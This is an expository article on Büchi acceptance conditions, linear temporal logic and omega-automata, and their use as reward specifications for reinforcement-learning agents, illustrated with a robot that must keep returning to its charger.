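# Büchi acceptance conditions and their use as goals for reinforcement learning

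## Never-ending tasks, infinite words and decision processes

A Büchi acceptance condition is a rule for sorting endless sequences into good and bad. A sequence is good if it makes a simple abstract machine, called an automaton, return to marked states infinitely often. Computer scientists have long used these rules to specify systems that should never stop, such as operating systems and industrial controllers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, now use them to state goals for tasks that never end.

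A robot that must keep returning to its charger has a goal of this kind. Suppose it works in a building with three rooms: a charging room, a hall and a cellar. From the charging room, its only move is into the hall, and that move always succeeds. From the hall, it can either cross the floor slowly or take a ramp. Crossing slowly brings it to the charger with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. The ramp brings it to the charger with probability 9/10 and otherwise drops it into the cellar, which it can never leave.

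The ramp looks better for a single attempt, with a 0.9 chance of success against 0.5. But a robot that takes the ramp on every trip will eventually fall, so it will fail the endless task. Stating this difference precisely requires terms from automata theory and the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

### Words that do not end

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. A finite word is a finite sequence of these symbols, and an infinite word is an endless one. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines an infinite word as a function from the natural numbers to the alphabet, so there is a symbol number 0, a symbol number 1, and so on without end. Two symbols are enough for the robot, c for a step at the charger and n for a step anywhere else. A robot that starts in the hall and reaches the charger on every trip produces n c n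 c n c …, while a robot that falls into the cellar on its third trip produces n c n c n n n n ….

A finite automaton reads a word one symbol at a time. It has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state and some of which are accepting. A transition rule gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Two states, Home and Away, are enough to track the robot. The automaton starts in Away, moves to Home whenever it reads c and to Away whenever it reads n, and Home is accepting. It accepts a finite word if it is in an accepting state when the word ends, so it accepts n c n c and rejects n c n.

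An infinite word has no end, so there is no final state to check. Applying the test for finite words to longer and longer beginnings of the word doesn't settle the matter either, because on n c n c n c … the result alternates between reject and accept forever. The Büchi condition instead requires infinitely many visits to an accepting state. This is stricter than requiring at least one beginning to pass, which would accept a robot that got home once and then stayed in the cellar forever. It is less strict than requiring every beginning to pass, which would reject any robot that ever left its charger.

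### The building as a decision process

The standard model of acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, write a labelled MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, A, T, AP, L):

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the state in which the agent starts.
- A is a finite set of actions.
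- T gives, for each state and each action available there, the probability of every possible next state.
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, meaning basic facts that are true or false in a state.
- L labels each state with the facts that are true in it.

For the robot, S is the set of three rooms and s₀ is the hall. When the robot takes the ramp, T gives probability 0.9 to the charging room and 0.1 to the cellar. L labels the charging room with the fact "charger" and leaves the other two rooms unlabelled. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

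As the robot moves, it produces an endless trajectory of states and actions, and the labels along the trajectory form an infinite word. (Strictly, each symbol is a set of facts. The symbol c is the set containing "charger", and n is the empty set.) A task specification refers only to this word, so the same specification applies to any building that has a charger.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general definition, it may depend on the whole history and may also randomise. A positional policy fixes one action for each state, as in "in the hall, always cross slowly". Usage varies, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses "memoryless" for the wider class of policies that depend only on the current state but may choose actions at random.

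A finite-memory policy can also keep track of a bounded amount of history. For example, "Take the ramp on the first trip and cross slowly ever after" needs one bit of memory. Some tasks require such memory. If the hall had doors to two offices and the robot had to keep visiting both forever, a positional policy would send it through the same door every time. The states of an automaton can supply the memory, which is one reason for pairing them with the states of the environment in a larger MDP, called the product.

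### Three ways to score a policy

Given a policy, chance alone decides the trajectory. The probabilities come from finite beginnings: as *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* sets out, one multiplies, step by step, the probability that the policy picks an action and the probability that the environment responds with a particular next state. If the robot always takes the ramp, the beginning hall, charger, hall, charger has probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81. These finite products then determine the probability of events that concern the whole endless trajectory, and the important one here is that the trajectory meets the specification. This is the satisfaction probability of a policy π from a state s:

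P(π, s) = Pr(the infinite word of labels meets the specification, starting in s and following π)

If the policy takes the ramp on every trip, the chance of at least ten returns is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, the chance of at least fifty is about 0.005, and the chance of infinitely many is 0. If it always crosses slowly, the satisfaction probability is 1. The chance of k failures in a row is 0.5ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows, so an endless streak of failures is possible but has probability 0. A policy that takes the ramp once and then always crosses slowly has a satisfaction probability of 0.9.

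Reinforcement learning more often scores policies by rewards, numbers that the agent receives as it acts. Write r₁, r₂, r₃, … for the rewards on successive steps. The expected discounted return weights later rewards less, by a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

D(π, s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the charger and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. Starting from the hall, the ramp policy has an expected discounted return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8²), about 2.12, and the slow policy has 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8²), about 1.79. The ramp policy therefore has the higher return, even though it is certain to fail eventually. At γ = 0.95, the slow policy has the higher return, about 6.78 compared with 4.79 for the ramp policy.

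Average reward drops the discount and measures the long-run reward per step:

R(π, s) = lim inf, as N grows without limit, of (1/N) × E[r₁ + … + r_N]

A round trip by the slow crossing takes three steps on average, one out and two back, so the slow policy's average reward is 1/3. The ramp policy's expected total number of returns is nine, so its average over N steps tends to 0 as N grows. For policies whose running average keeps swinging up and down, the "lim inf" takes the lowest level to which the average keeps coming back. Hahn and colleagues take the highest such level instead. The choice does not matter for the best policies because, as Kazemi and colleagues note, a finite MDP with bounded rewards has optimal policies that depend only on the current state and whose average converges.

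Average reward and satisfaction probability favor the same policy in the three-room building, but they can rank policies differently. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that always reaches its target every tenth step with one that has a 0.5 probability of reaching it at every step and a 0.5 probability of never reaching it. With one unit of reward per visit, the first policy has an average reward of 0.1 and a satisfaction probability of 1, while the second has 0.5 for both. The second policy therefore has the higher average reward but the lower satisfaction probability.

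### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

If T and the rewards are known, linear programming finds an optimal policy for discounted or average reward in polynomial time. Reinforcement learning is for agents that do not have T and can only act, see where they end up and collect the reward. A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities from this experience and then computes a policy from the estimates. A model-free learner goes without such a model. Q-learning, the classic model-free method, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the correction

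Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and what the latest step suggests. If every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the robot's first successful slow crossing lifts the entry for that action to 0.1. In a finite MDP the estimates converge to the true optimal values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But those are optimal values for the discounted return, so with γ = 0.8 a perfectly trained robot takes the ramp.

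In episodic learning, the interaction is split into episodes, and the environment returns to a starting state after each one, as with mazes and games of tic-tac-toe. In continuing learning, the interaction is unbroken; Kazemi and colleagues give process control as an example. If the robot falls into the cellar during episodic training, the fall ends only that episode, because someone carries the robot out. In continuing training, it stays there and learns nothing more of use. But an episode is finite, so it can't contain infinitely many returns to a charger.

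Resets also make learning easier in environments without a cellar. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested four deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which use neural networks instead of Q-learning's table. They trained each algorithm ten times, for 3 million steps each time, on five simulated robots that never went back to a starting state. They compared these tasks with versions that had random resets, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step.

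On Swimmer, a robot that moves by undulating, resets raised the final reward rate of the SAC algorithm by 1,384 percent, measured from the level of random behaviour. On Pusher, a robot arm that shoves an object to a target, no algorithm gained more than 2 percent. Wan and colleagues found that resets helped by moving agents out of poor states where they had got stuck, and by keeping them near the start, which left fewer states to learn about. Swimmer's angles, for instance, can grow without limit. When the researchers wrapped them into a single turn, without changing how the robot moves, three of the four algorithms improved by between 347 and 1,608 percent with no resets.

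An agent can also do well on the continuing measure but badly on the episodic one. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) compared an episodic and a continuing version of SAC on a simulated hopping robot, both with resets during training. After a million steps, the continuing version had the higher reward per step in most trials, but its total reward per episode was much lower.

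### Temporal logic

"Return to the charger again and again, forever" is clear enough in English, but longer requirements soon become ambiguous. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for properties of infinite words. Its formulas start from basic facts such as "charger" and combine them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (written →). Four further operators refer to time, and each is true or false at a given position in a word:

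- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the next position.
- ψ U φ ("until") holds if φ holds now or at some later position, and ψ holds at every position before that one.
- F φ ("finally") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("globally") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.

X and U are the basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates "not F not φ". A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. Hahn and colleagues give (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) as a typical requirement, which means that the agent must eventually stay in goal states forever and must never enter a trap.

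The formula GF a expresses recurrence: at every position, a holds now or later, or equivalently, a holds infinitely often. It is true of a b a b a b … and also of a b a b b a b b b a …, where the gaps keep growing, because the formula doesn't limit the time between occurrences of a. It is false of a a a b b b b …, where a stops for good. Adding a finite string of symbols to the front of a word, or cutting one off, never changes whether GF a is true. Kazemi and colleagues call properties that survive both operations fairness specifications. The robot's task, GF charger, is one of these, so a thousand wasted steps at the start don't affect whether the robot can still satisfy it.

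Reversing the operators gives FG a, which means "from some point on, a always holds". This property is called persistence. The word b b a a a a … satisfies it, but a b a b a b … does not, because b recurs forever. Every word that satisfies FG a also satisfies GF a, but the converse fails, since a b a b a b … satisfies only GF a. FG charger requires the robot to eventually stay at the charger forever, which is impossible here because the only move from the charging room leads out of it.

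The formula G(request → F grant) means "whenever a request occurs, a grant occurs at that step or later". In the examples below, r is a step with a request, g is a step with a grant and n is a step with neither. The word r g n n n … satisfies the formula, and so does r r r g n n n …, because one grant can answer several requests. A word with no requests satisfies it trivially. The word r g r n n n … does not satisfy the formula, because no grant follows its last request.

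## What it means to visit accepting states infinitely often

The automaton that tracked the robot had two states, Home and Away, and it accepted the endless words on which it returned to Home infinitely often. The general definition has five parts. Kupferman, in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, writes a Büchi automaton as a tuple, which with F for the accepting set reads (Σ, Q, Q₀, δ, F):

- Σ is a finite alphabet.
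- Q is a finite set of states, and Q₀ is a non-empty set of initial states within it.
- δ gives, for each state and symbol, the set of states to which the automaton can move next.
- F is the set of accepting states.

A run on an infinite word is an infinite sequence of states r = q₀, q₁, q₂, … that starts in Q₀ and follows δ at every step. Write inf(r) for the set of states that appear in r infinitely many times. The run is accepting if

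inf(r) ∩ F ≠ ∅

which means that at least one accepting state is among those that keep coming back. The automaton accepts a word if it has at least one accepting run on it. If there is one initial state, and δ always gives exactly one next state, the automaton is deterministic and has exactly one run on each word. Otherwise it is nondeterministic. It may then have many runs on the same word, or none, and a single accepting run is enough. A language, meaning a set of words, is omega-regular if it consists of exactly the words that some nondeterministic Büchi automaton accepts.

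### No deadline and no minimum frequency

Over the alphabet {a, b}, the Home and Away automaton becomes a deterministic automaton for GF a, with q_a for Home, q_b for Away and F = {q_a}. Writing ω for endless repetition, here is how it handles three words:

- On (ab)^ω, the run is q_b q_a q_b q_a …, so inf(r) = {q_a, q_b} and the automaton accepts.
- On ab^ω, the run is q_b q_a q_b q_b q_b …, so inf(r) = {q_b} and the automaton rejects. The single visit to q_a counts for nothing, and a million visits followed by b^ω would count for nothing too.
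- On a b a bb a bbbb a …, where the gaps between a's have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the run spends longer and longer in q_b but always comes back. Again inf(r) = {q_a, q_b}, and the automaton accepts.

The third word has 10 a's among its first 1,033 symbols, after ten gaps, and 20 among its first 1,048,595, after twenty. Yet its run has the same inf(r) as the run on (ab)^ω, so the Büchi condition bounds neither the frequency of visits nor the wait for the next one. A designer who needs the robot back within ten steps has to specify that separately.

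### Loops and the emptiness test

A run is infinite and Q is finite, so at least one state must appear infinitely often. For the same reason, a run that visits F infinitely often must visit some particular state in F infinitely often. Kupferman also points out that all the states in inf(r) can reach one another, since the run moves between any two of them infinitely often.

Any Büchi automaton that accepts at least one word also accepts a word that eventually settles into a repeating pattern. Take an accepting run and an accepting state q that it visits infinitely often. Let x be the finite word read by some visit to q, and let y be the non-empty word read between that visit and a later one. Reading y takes the automaton from q back to q, and it can repeat this loop forever, so it accepts xy^ω. For example, any automaton that accepts the word with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which never settles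 into a repeating pattern, must also accept some word that does. Büchi (1962) used this argument in *On a Decision Method in Restricted Second Order Arithmetic*, the paper from which the condition takes its name.

For an accepting state q, let U be the set of finite words that lead from an initial state to q, and V the set of non-empty finite words that lead from q back to q. By the same reasoning, the automaton accepts exactly the words that consist of one word from U followed by an infinite sequence of words from V, for some accepting q. Farwer derives from this that the languages of Büchi automata are the finite unions of sets U·V^ω, where U and V are regular, meaning that finite automata recognise them. In the automaton for GF a, both U and V contain the finite words that end in a, and the word with growing gaps splits into a, ba, bba, bbbba and so on.

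Deciding whether an automaton accepts anything at all is then a matter of searching a graph whose nodes are the states and whose edges are the transitions:

1. Find every state that is reachable from an initial state.
2. Divide these states into strongly connected components, the largest groups within which every state can reach every other.
3. Look for a component that contains an accepting state and at least one transition from the component to itself.

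If such a component exists, a path to it and a loop inside it give an accepted word; otherwise, the language is empty. Standard algorithms check this in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. Büchi's original procedure also settles the question by bounding the length of the words to try, but it can leave exponentially many candidates.

Engineers use the emptiness test to check systems against specifications. They build an automaton that accepts exactly the system behaviours that violate the specification, then test whether its language is empty. If it isn't, the loop the search finds is an example of the fault.

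### Accepting states or accepting transitions

The accepting marks can also be placed on transitions. A run is then accepting if it uses at least one marked transition infinitely often. An automaton for GF a then needs only one state, with a marked loop for the letter a and an unmarked loop for b. With marks on states, the same automaton would accept either every word or none, because every run stays in its single state forever.

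To turn state marks into transition marks, one marks every transition that leaves an accepting state, which adds no states. To go the other way, one can make two copies of each state, an accepting copy for arrivals by a marked transition and a non-accepting copy for all other arrivals. This at most doubles the number of states. Often only some states need a second copy, but Casares (2025), in *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*, shows that finding the smallest such automaton is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

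Büchi put the acceptance condition on states, and nearly every handbook did the same for more than fifty years. Casares attributes this mainly to the model's origin in automata on finite words, where final states are the natural choice, and argues that the condition should now go on transitions by default. One of his reasons is that a path through a graph is a sequence of edges, so two different paths can pass through the same states in the same order. Marks on states cannot distinguish such paths.

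The choice also affects the size of the product in which an agent learns. With the robot's three rooms, a two-state automaton produces at most six pairs of room and automaton state, while a one-state automaton produces only three.

### Several things forever

Many tasks require more than one event to recur. The formula GF a ∧ GF b requires infinitely many a's and infinitely many b's, which need not occur at the same moments. A generalized Büchi condition expresses this directly with sets F₁, …, F_k, and a run r is accepting if inf(r) ∩ Fᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k. On the two-state automaton above, F₁ = {q_a} and F₂ = {q_b} give GF a ∧ GF b.

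A single accepting set can express the same condition, but not through the obvious construction, which runs two Büchi automata side by side and accepts if both are in accepting states at the same time infinitely often. In Kupferman's counterexample, two automata each alternate between two states while reading a^ω, one accepting at even steps and the other at odd steps. Each accepts a^ω, but they are never in accepting states at the same time, so the combined automaton accepts nothing.

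The counting construction solves this by taking the sets in turn. It makes k copies of the automaton. A run starts in copy 1 and stays in copy i until it reaches a state in Fᵢ. Its next transition then leads to copy i + 1, or back to copy 1 if i = k. The accepting states are those of F₁ in copy 1. Between two visits to these states, the run must pass through every copy and so visit every set. If the original automaton has n states, the new one has n·k.

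For GF a ∧ GF b, this gives four states:

| State | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|
| (q_b, 1), initial | (q_a, 1) | (q_b, 1) |
| (q_a, 1), accepting | (q_a, 2) | (q_b, 2) |
| (q_a, 2) | (q_a, 2) | (q_b, 2) |
| (q_b, 2) | (q_a, 1) | (q_b, 1) |

On (ab)^ω, the run alternates between (q_a, 1) and (q_b, 2) after the first step, so the automaton accepts. On ab^ω, the run passes through (q_a, 1) and (q_b, 2) and then stays in (q_b, 1) forever. On a^ω, it eventually stays in (q_a, 2) forever. The automaton rejects both words.

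Some visits don't move the run to the next copy. On (abb)^ω, the second b of each group takes the run to q_b in copy 1, where only a visit to q_a would move it on. If both letters occur infinitely often, the run still changes copies infinitely often, because the letter required for the next change always appears eventually.

The two q_b rows of the table have the same successors and neither state is accepting, so one can merge them. That leaves three states, the fewest possible for a deterministic automaton with marks on states, since Kupferman notes that two are not enough. The copy number acts as a bit of memory, like the memory the robot with two offices needed to know which door to take next.

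### Other acceptance conditions

Büchi's condition is one of several that depend only on inf(r). The table compares them using an automaton over {a, b, c} with states q_a, q_b and q_c, which moves to the state named after each letter it reads. So inf(r) contains exactly the states whose letters occur infinitely often. The table also includes the test for finite words, which depends only on the last state.

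| Condition | A run r is accepting if | Example | Accepted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-word | its last state is in F | F = {q_a} | finite words ending in a |
| Büchi | inf(r) ∩ F ≠ ∅ | F = {q_a} | GF a |
| Co-Büchi | inf(r) ∩ F = ∅ | F = {q_a} | FG ¬a |
| Rabin | for some pair (αᵢ, βᵢ), inf(r) ∩ αᵢ ≠ ∅ and inf(r) ∩ βᵢ = ∅ | the single pair ({q_a}, {q_b}) | GF a ∧ FG ¬b |
| Parity | the smallest number on a state in inf(r) is even | q_a has 2, q_b has 3, q_c has 4 | GF a ∨ FG ¬b |
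| Muller | inf(r) is one of the listed sets | the single set {q_a, q_b} | GF a ∧ GF b ∧ FG ¬c |

The word (abc)^ω, in which all three letters recur, satisfies the Büchi and parity examples and fails the co-Büchi, Rabin and Muller ones. The parity example is equivalent to "if b recurs, then a recurs". If b stands for a request and a for a grant, the system need not grant anything when requests eventually stop.

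The co-Büchi condition is the negation of the Büchi condition for the same set F, so every run satisfies exactly one of them. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states while keeping the Büchi condition does not negate it. On the two-state automaton for GF a, the swap produces GF b, and the word (ab)^ω satisfies both formulas. To exclude every word with infinitely many a's, the acceptance condition must require that runs visit q_a only finitely often.

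A Büchi condition F is also a special case of the last three conditions in the table. It is equivalent to the Rabin pair (F, ∅), to a parity condition with 2 on the states in F and 3 on all others, and to a Muller condition that lists every set of states containing a member of F. Nondeterministic automata recognize the same languages with these richer conditions as with Büchi conditions. Kupferman converts a Rabin automaton with n states and k pairs into an equivalent nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most n(k + 1) states. Deterministic automata, however, recognize more languages with the richer conditions. Even so, a Rabin condition is a poor basis for a learning agent's rewards, because it requires the agent to visit some states infinitely often and eventually stop visiting others.

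### Recurrence among the temporal properties

Acceptance conditions classify runs. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classify the requirements themselves, by how many finite beginnings of a word must pass some test. Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2023), in *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*, trace the scheme to a 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck. If the test is "ends in a", the four basic classes produce four familiar formulas:

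- Safety requires every non-empty beginning to pass, which gives G a.
- Guarantee requires at least one beginning to pass, which gives F a.
- Recurrence requires infinitely many beginnings to pass, which gives GF a.
- Persistence requires all but finitely many beginnings to pass, which gives FG a.

The formula G(request → F grant) expresses a recurrence property whose test is "no request is still waiting". In r g r n n n …, for example, r g is the only non-empty beginning that passes. By contrast, "the robot is never away from the charger for more than ten steps in a row" is a safety property, because one overlong absence violates it permanently.

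The complement of a safety property is a guarantee property, and the complement of a recurrence property is a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli also show that every safety or guarantee property is both a recurrence property and a persistence property. For example, G a is a recurrence property because it holds exactly when infinitely many beginnings of the sequence contain only a's. If one beginning contains anything else, so does every longer one, so infinitely many beginnings can pass this test only if all of them do.

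The reverse inclusion fails. GF a isn't a safety property, since any finite beginning can still be followed by infinitely many a's. Nor is it a guarantee property, since any finite beginning can also be followed by b's alone. An observer can therefore neither confirm nor refute it after finitely many steps.

Two larger classes complete the scheme. Obligation contains the Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, which are exactly the properties that belong to both recurrence and persistence. Reactivity contains the Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), which applies the classification to the goals of learning agents, gives GF a ∧ FG b as an example of reactivity. Esparza and colleagues note that this class contains every property that LTL can express, and *Closure and Complexity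 of Temporal Causality* (2025) equates it with the omega-regular properties. Spot, a library for temporal logic and automata, has a function that takes a formula and returns its class.

If a finite automaton can test the prefixes, the recurrence properties are exactly the languages of deterministic Büchi automata. This is because a deterministic automaton has a single run on each word, and that run visits an accepting state each time the prefix read so far passes the test.

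### Büchi's decision method

Büchi's paper gives a method for deciding whether any given sentence of a certain logical theory is true, a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Büchi called the theory SC, for "sequential calculus". Its sentences are about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They can use the step from t to t + 1, and they can apply "for all" and "there exists" to individual numbers and to sets of numbers. For example, the sentence "there is a set that contains 0 and, for every t, contains exactly one of t and t + 1" is true because the even numbers form such a set.

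The connection with automata is that a set of natural numbers is an infinite word, with "yes" at position t if t belongs to the set and "no" otherwise. Several sets together form a word over a larger alphabet. Büchi proved that every formula of SC about a tuple of sets i is equivalent to one of the form

∃r: K[r(0)] and, for all t, H[i(t), r(t), r(t+1)] and, for infinitely many t, L[r(t)]

This is a nondeterministic Büchi automaton in logical notation. The word is i, the run is r, K specifies the initial states, H is the transition rule, and L specifies the accepting states. Büchi defined "for infinitely many t" as "for every x there is a t greater than x", which is the same idea as GF.

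The conversion works through a formula piece by piece, and negation is the hardest piece. The negation of "some run is accepting" is "every run fails", and Büchi had to restate this as "some run of another automaton is accepting". He used a theorem of Frank Ramsey's, which implies that if all finite words are sorted into finitely many classes, any infinite word can be cut at infinitely many points so that the stretches between any two cuts all belong to the same class. *The logical strength of Büchi's decidability theorem* (2016) points out that a later proof by Saharon Shelah, which uses no automata, still depends on a restricted form of Ramsey's theorem. According to Kupferman, Büchi's construction turns an automaton with n states into one whose size is doubly exponential in n, while the best later constructions need 2^O(n log n) states, which matches the known lower bound.

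Once a whole sentence is in this form, it is true exactly when the automaton has an accepting run, which can be checked using the argument about repeated states. The method depends on SC containing little arithmetic, and Büchi notes that adding the function 2x makes the theory undecidable. But SC can still describe what a circuit should do over time, and Büchi saw the practical value of his method in checking whether a proposed circuit meets such a description.

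## Why Büchi automata need nondeterminism

The automata for GF a and for GF a ∧ GF b were deterministic, so each word had a single run. The persistence property FG a, "from some point on, always a", would suit a robot that may wander but must eventually stay in one room forever. Over the alphabet {a, b}, it means that only finitely many b's occur. A deterministic automaton can express this with a co-Büchi condition but not with a Büchi condition. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express it and needs only two states.

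### One accepting run is enough

A nondeterministic automaton needs only one accepting run to accept a word, so it rejects the word only if every run fails. The automaton for FG a has a starting state q₀ and an accepting state q₁:

- In q₀, reading b leads back to q₀, while reading a leads either back to q₀ or on to q₁.
- In q₁, reading a leads back to q₁, and there is no transition for b.

A path that is in q₁ when the next letter is b gets stuck, and it does not count as a run because runs are infinite. In *Finite-state Automata on Infinite Inputs*, Mukund describes the move to q₁ as a guess that the forbidden letter will not appear again.

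Consider b a b a a a …, which has two b's and then a forever. The paths differ only in when they move to q₁:

| Move to q₁ | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| never | q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ … | a run, but not accepting |
| on the first a | q₀ q₀ q₁, then stuck | not a run |
| on the second a | q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₁ q₁ … | an accepting run |
| on the third a | q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₁ … | an accepting run |

Each later a gives one more accepting run, so the automaton accepts the word even though one run never leaves q₀. On (ab)^ω, every path that moves to q₁ gets stuck one letter later. The only infinite run stays in q₀, so the automaton rejects the word.

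This kind of guessing involves no chance. The transitions have no probabilities, and acceptance depends only on whether a suitable run exists.

### Why no deterministic automaton works

Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton D accepts exactly the words with finitely many b's. Kupferman and Mukund both give the following construction of a word that D misclassifies.

1. The word a^ω contains no b, so D accepts it. Its run is therefore in an accepting state after some finite beginning u₁, which consists only of a's.
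2. The word u₁ b a^ω contains one b, so D accepts it too. D is deterministic, so its run on this word starts with the same states as before while it reads u₁. After the b, the run must still visit accepting states infinitely often. It is therefore in one after some longer beginning u₂, which consists of u₁, a b and then only a's.
3. The word u₂ b a^ω contains two b's, and the same reasoning gives a beginning u₃, which consists of u₂, another b and then only a's.
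4. This can continue forever. Each beginning extends the previous one, so together they define a single infinite word w.
5. The run of D on w is in an accepting state at the end of u₁, of u₂, of u₃ and so on, so D accepts w. But w contains infinitely many b's, so D should reject it.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so adding states would not help. Kupferman uses the fact that D has finitely many states to construct a counterexample that eventually repeats. Two of the beginnings must lead D to the same accepting state. The longer one extends the shorter by a stretch that contains a b, and repeating that stretch forever gives another word that D wrongly accepts.

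*ω-Automata* (Wilke, 2016) gives a proof that ends in the opposite error. Suppose D has n states and correctly rejects (a^n b)^ω, in which n a's precede every b. Its run on this word eventually stops visiting accepting states. During any later block of n a's, the run passes through n + 1 states, so some state repeats. D therefore has a loop that reads only a's and contains no accepting state. If the word continues with only a's from there, the run stays in this loop forever, and D rejects a word with finitely many b's.

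### Where the proof breaks

The two-state automaton for FG a escapes the first argument at step 2. Take u₁ = a, u₂ = aba and u₃ = ababa, so that w is (ab)^ω. For each of these beginnings, some path ends in q₁:

- On a, it is q₀ q₁.
- On aba, it is q₀ q₀ q₀ q₁.
- On ababa, it is q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₀ q₁.

At the first a, the path on a moves to q₁ but the path on aba stays in q₀, so the longer path does not extend the shorter one. In Kupferman's words, the different runs "need not extend each other". Each path visits q₁ only once, at its end, and no infinite run combines these visits. In a deterministic automaton, the run on a longer beginning of a word always extends the run on a shorter one, so the accepting visits accumulate.

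The subset construction, the usual method for making finite-word automata deterministic, fails for the same reason. It tracks the set of all states the automaton could be in, and a set is accepting if it contains an accepting state. For the FG a automaton, reading a always leads to {q₀, q₁} and reading b always leads to {q₀}. The result is the Home and Away automaton with different state names, which accepts GF a instead of FG a. The sets record that some path has just reached q₁, but not whether that path can continue.

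### What deterministic Büchi automata accept

The limit of a set R of finite words is the set of infinite words that have infinitely many prefixes in R. The recurrence properties that deterministic Büchi automata accept are exactly the limits of regular languages. Each automaton accepts the limit of the language it accepts when it reads finite words. Mukund's version of the proof shows that FG a is not the limit of any set of finite words, regular or not.

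Different regular languages can have the same limit. For example, "ends in a" and "ends in a and contains an even number of a's" both have the limit GF a. According to Kupferman, this is why a language can have several different smallest deterministic Büchi automata. Finding one is NP-complete, whereas deterministic automata on finite words can be minimized in polynomial time.

One can test whether a language needs nondeterminism by taking a deterministic automaton for it with a richer condition, such as a Muller condition, and examining the sets of states that a run can visit infinitely often. The language has a deterministic Büchi automaton exactly when every such set that contains an accepted set is also accepted. In the Home and Away automaton, a Muller condition for FG a accepts {q_a} but rejects the larger set {q_a, q_b}, so FG a needs nondeterminism. The condition for GF a accepts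 both sets, so GF a passes the test. If the automaton has a Rabin condition and its language passes, Kupferman shows that a suitable choice of accepting states turns it into a Büchi automaton for the same language without adding states.

Nondeterminism can save states even when an equivalent deterministic automaton exists. *History-Deterministic Büchi Automata are Succinct* (2026) constructs a Büchi automaton smaller than every equivalent deterministic one, even though its choices can be made using only the letters read so far.

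### Omega-regular languages and their complements

Nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise the omega-regular languages, a larger class than the limits of regular languages. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020) describes the omega-regular languages as exactly those that can be built from deterministic Büchi languages with "and", "or" and "not". For instance, FG a is the negation of GF b.

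The class is closed under union, intersection and complement. Two automata with n₁ and n₂ states can be combined for union by placing them side by side and letting a run start in either, which gives n₁ + n₂ states. For intersection, the counting construction needs at most 2n₁n₂ states.

A deterministic Büchi automaton is easy to complement. The complement must accept a word exactly when the original automaton's single run on it visits accepting states only finitely often. To build it, take two copies of the original and remove the accepting states from the second. A run can move from the first copy to the second at any time but can't go back, and the accepting states are those in the second copy. The move is a guess that the original run will visit no more accepting states, so the new automaton is nondeterministic. If the original has n states, the new one has at most 2n. This construction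 turns the automaton for GF a into a three-state automaton for FG b.

The same construction does not work for a nondeterministic automaton, because it accepts a word if *some* run of the original automaton is rejecting, while the complement requires *every* run to be rejecting. For example, the two-state automaton for FG a has a rejecting run on every word, the one that never leaves q₀, so the construction produces an automaton that accepts every word.

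A correct construction has to follow all the runs at once. Viswanathan (2018), in *Automata on Infinite Words*, counts four broad approaches, based on Ramsey's theorem, determinization, ranks and slices. Kupferman sets out the rank-based approach in full. At each position in the word, every state that some path could have reached gets a number from 0 to 2n. The numbers cannot rise along a path, and accepting states can have only even numbers. Along an infinite path the number can fall only finitely often, so it eventually stays constant. If it settles on an odd number along every infinite path, no path visits accepting states infinitely often, and the original automaton rejects the word. Kupferman also proves that such a numbering exists whenever the automaton rejects a word. The complement automaton guesses the numbering as it reads the word and checks that the numbering follows the rules.

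In the FG a automaton, for example, numbering q₀ as 1 and q₁ as 0 works on (ab)^ω, because the only infinite path stays in q₀, where the number is always 1. No numbering works on a^ω, because one path eventually stays in q₁, which must have an even number.

The numberings make the complement large, and some of that growth is unavoidable. Kupferman presents a family of languages that have nondeterministic Büchi automata with n + 1 states, but whose complements need at least n! states. For n = 10, the language has an 11-state automaton, while any automaton for its complement has at least 3,628,800 states. For an 11-state automaton on finite words, the subset construction gives a complement with at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

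### McNaughton's theorem and Safra's construction

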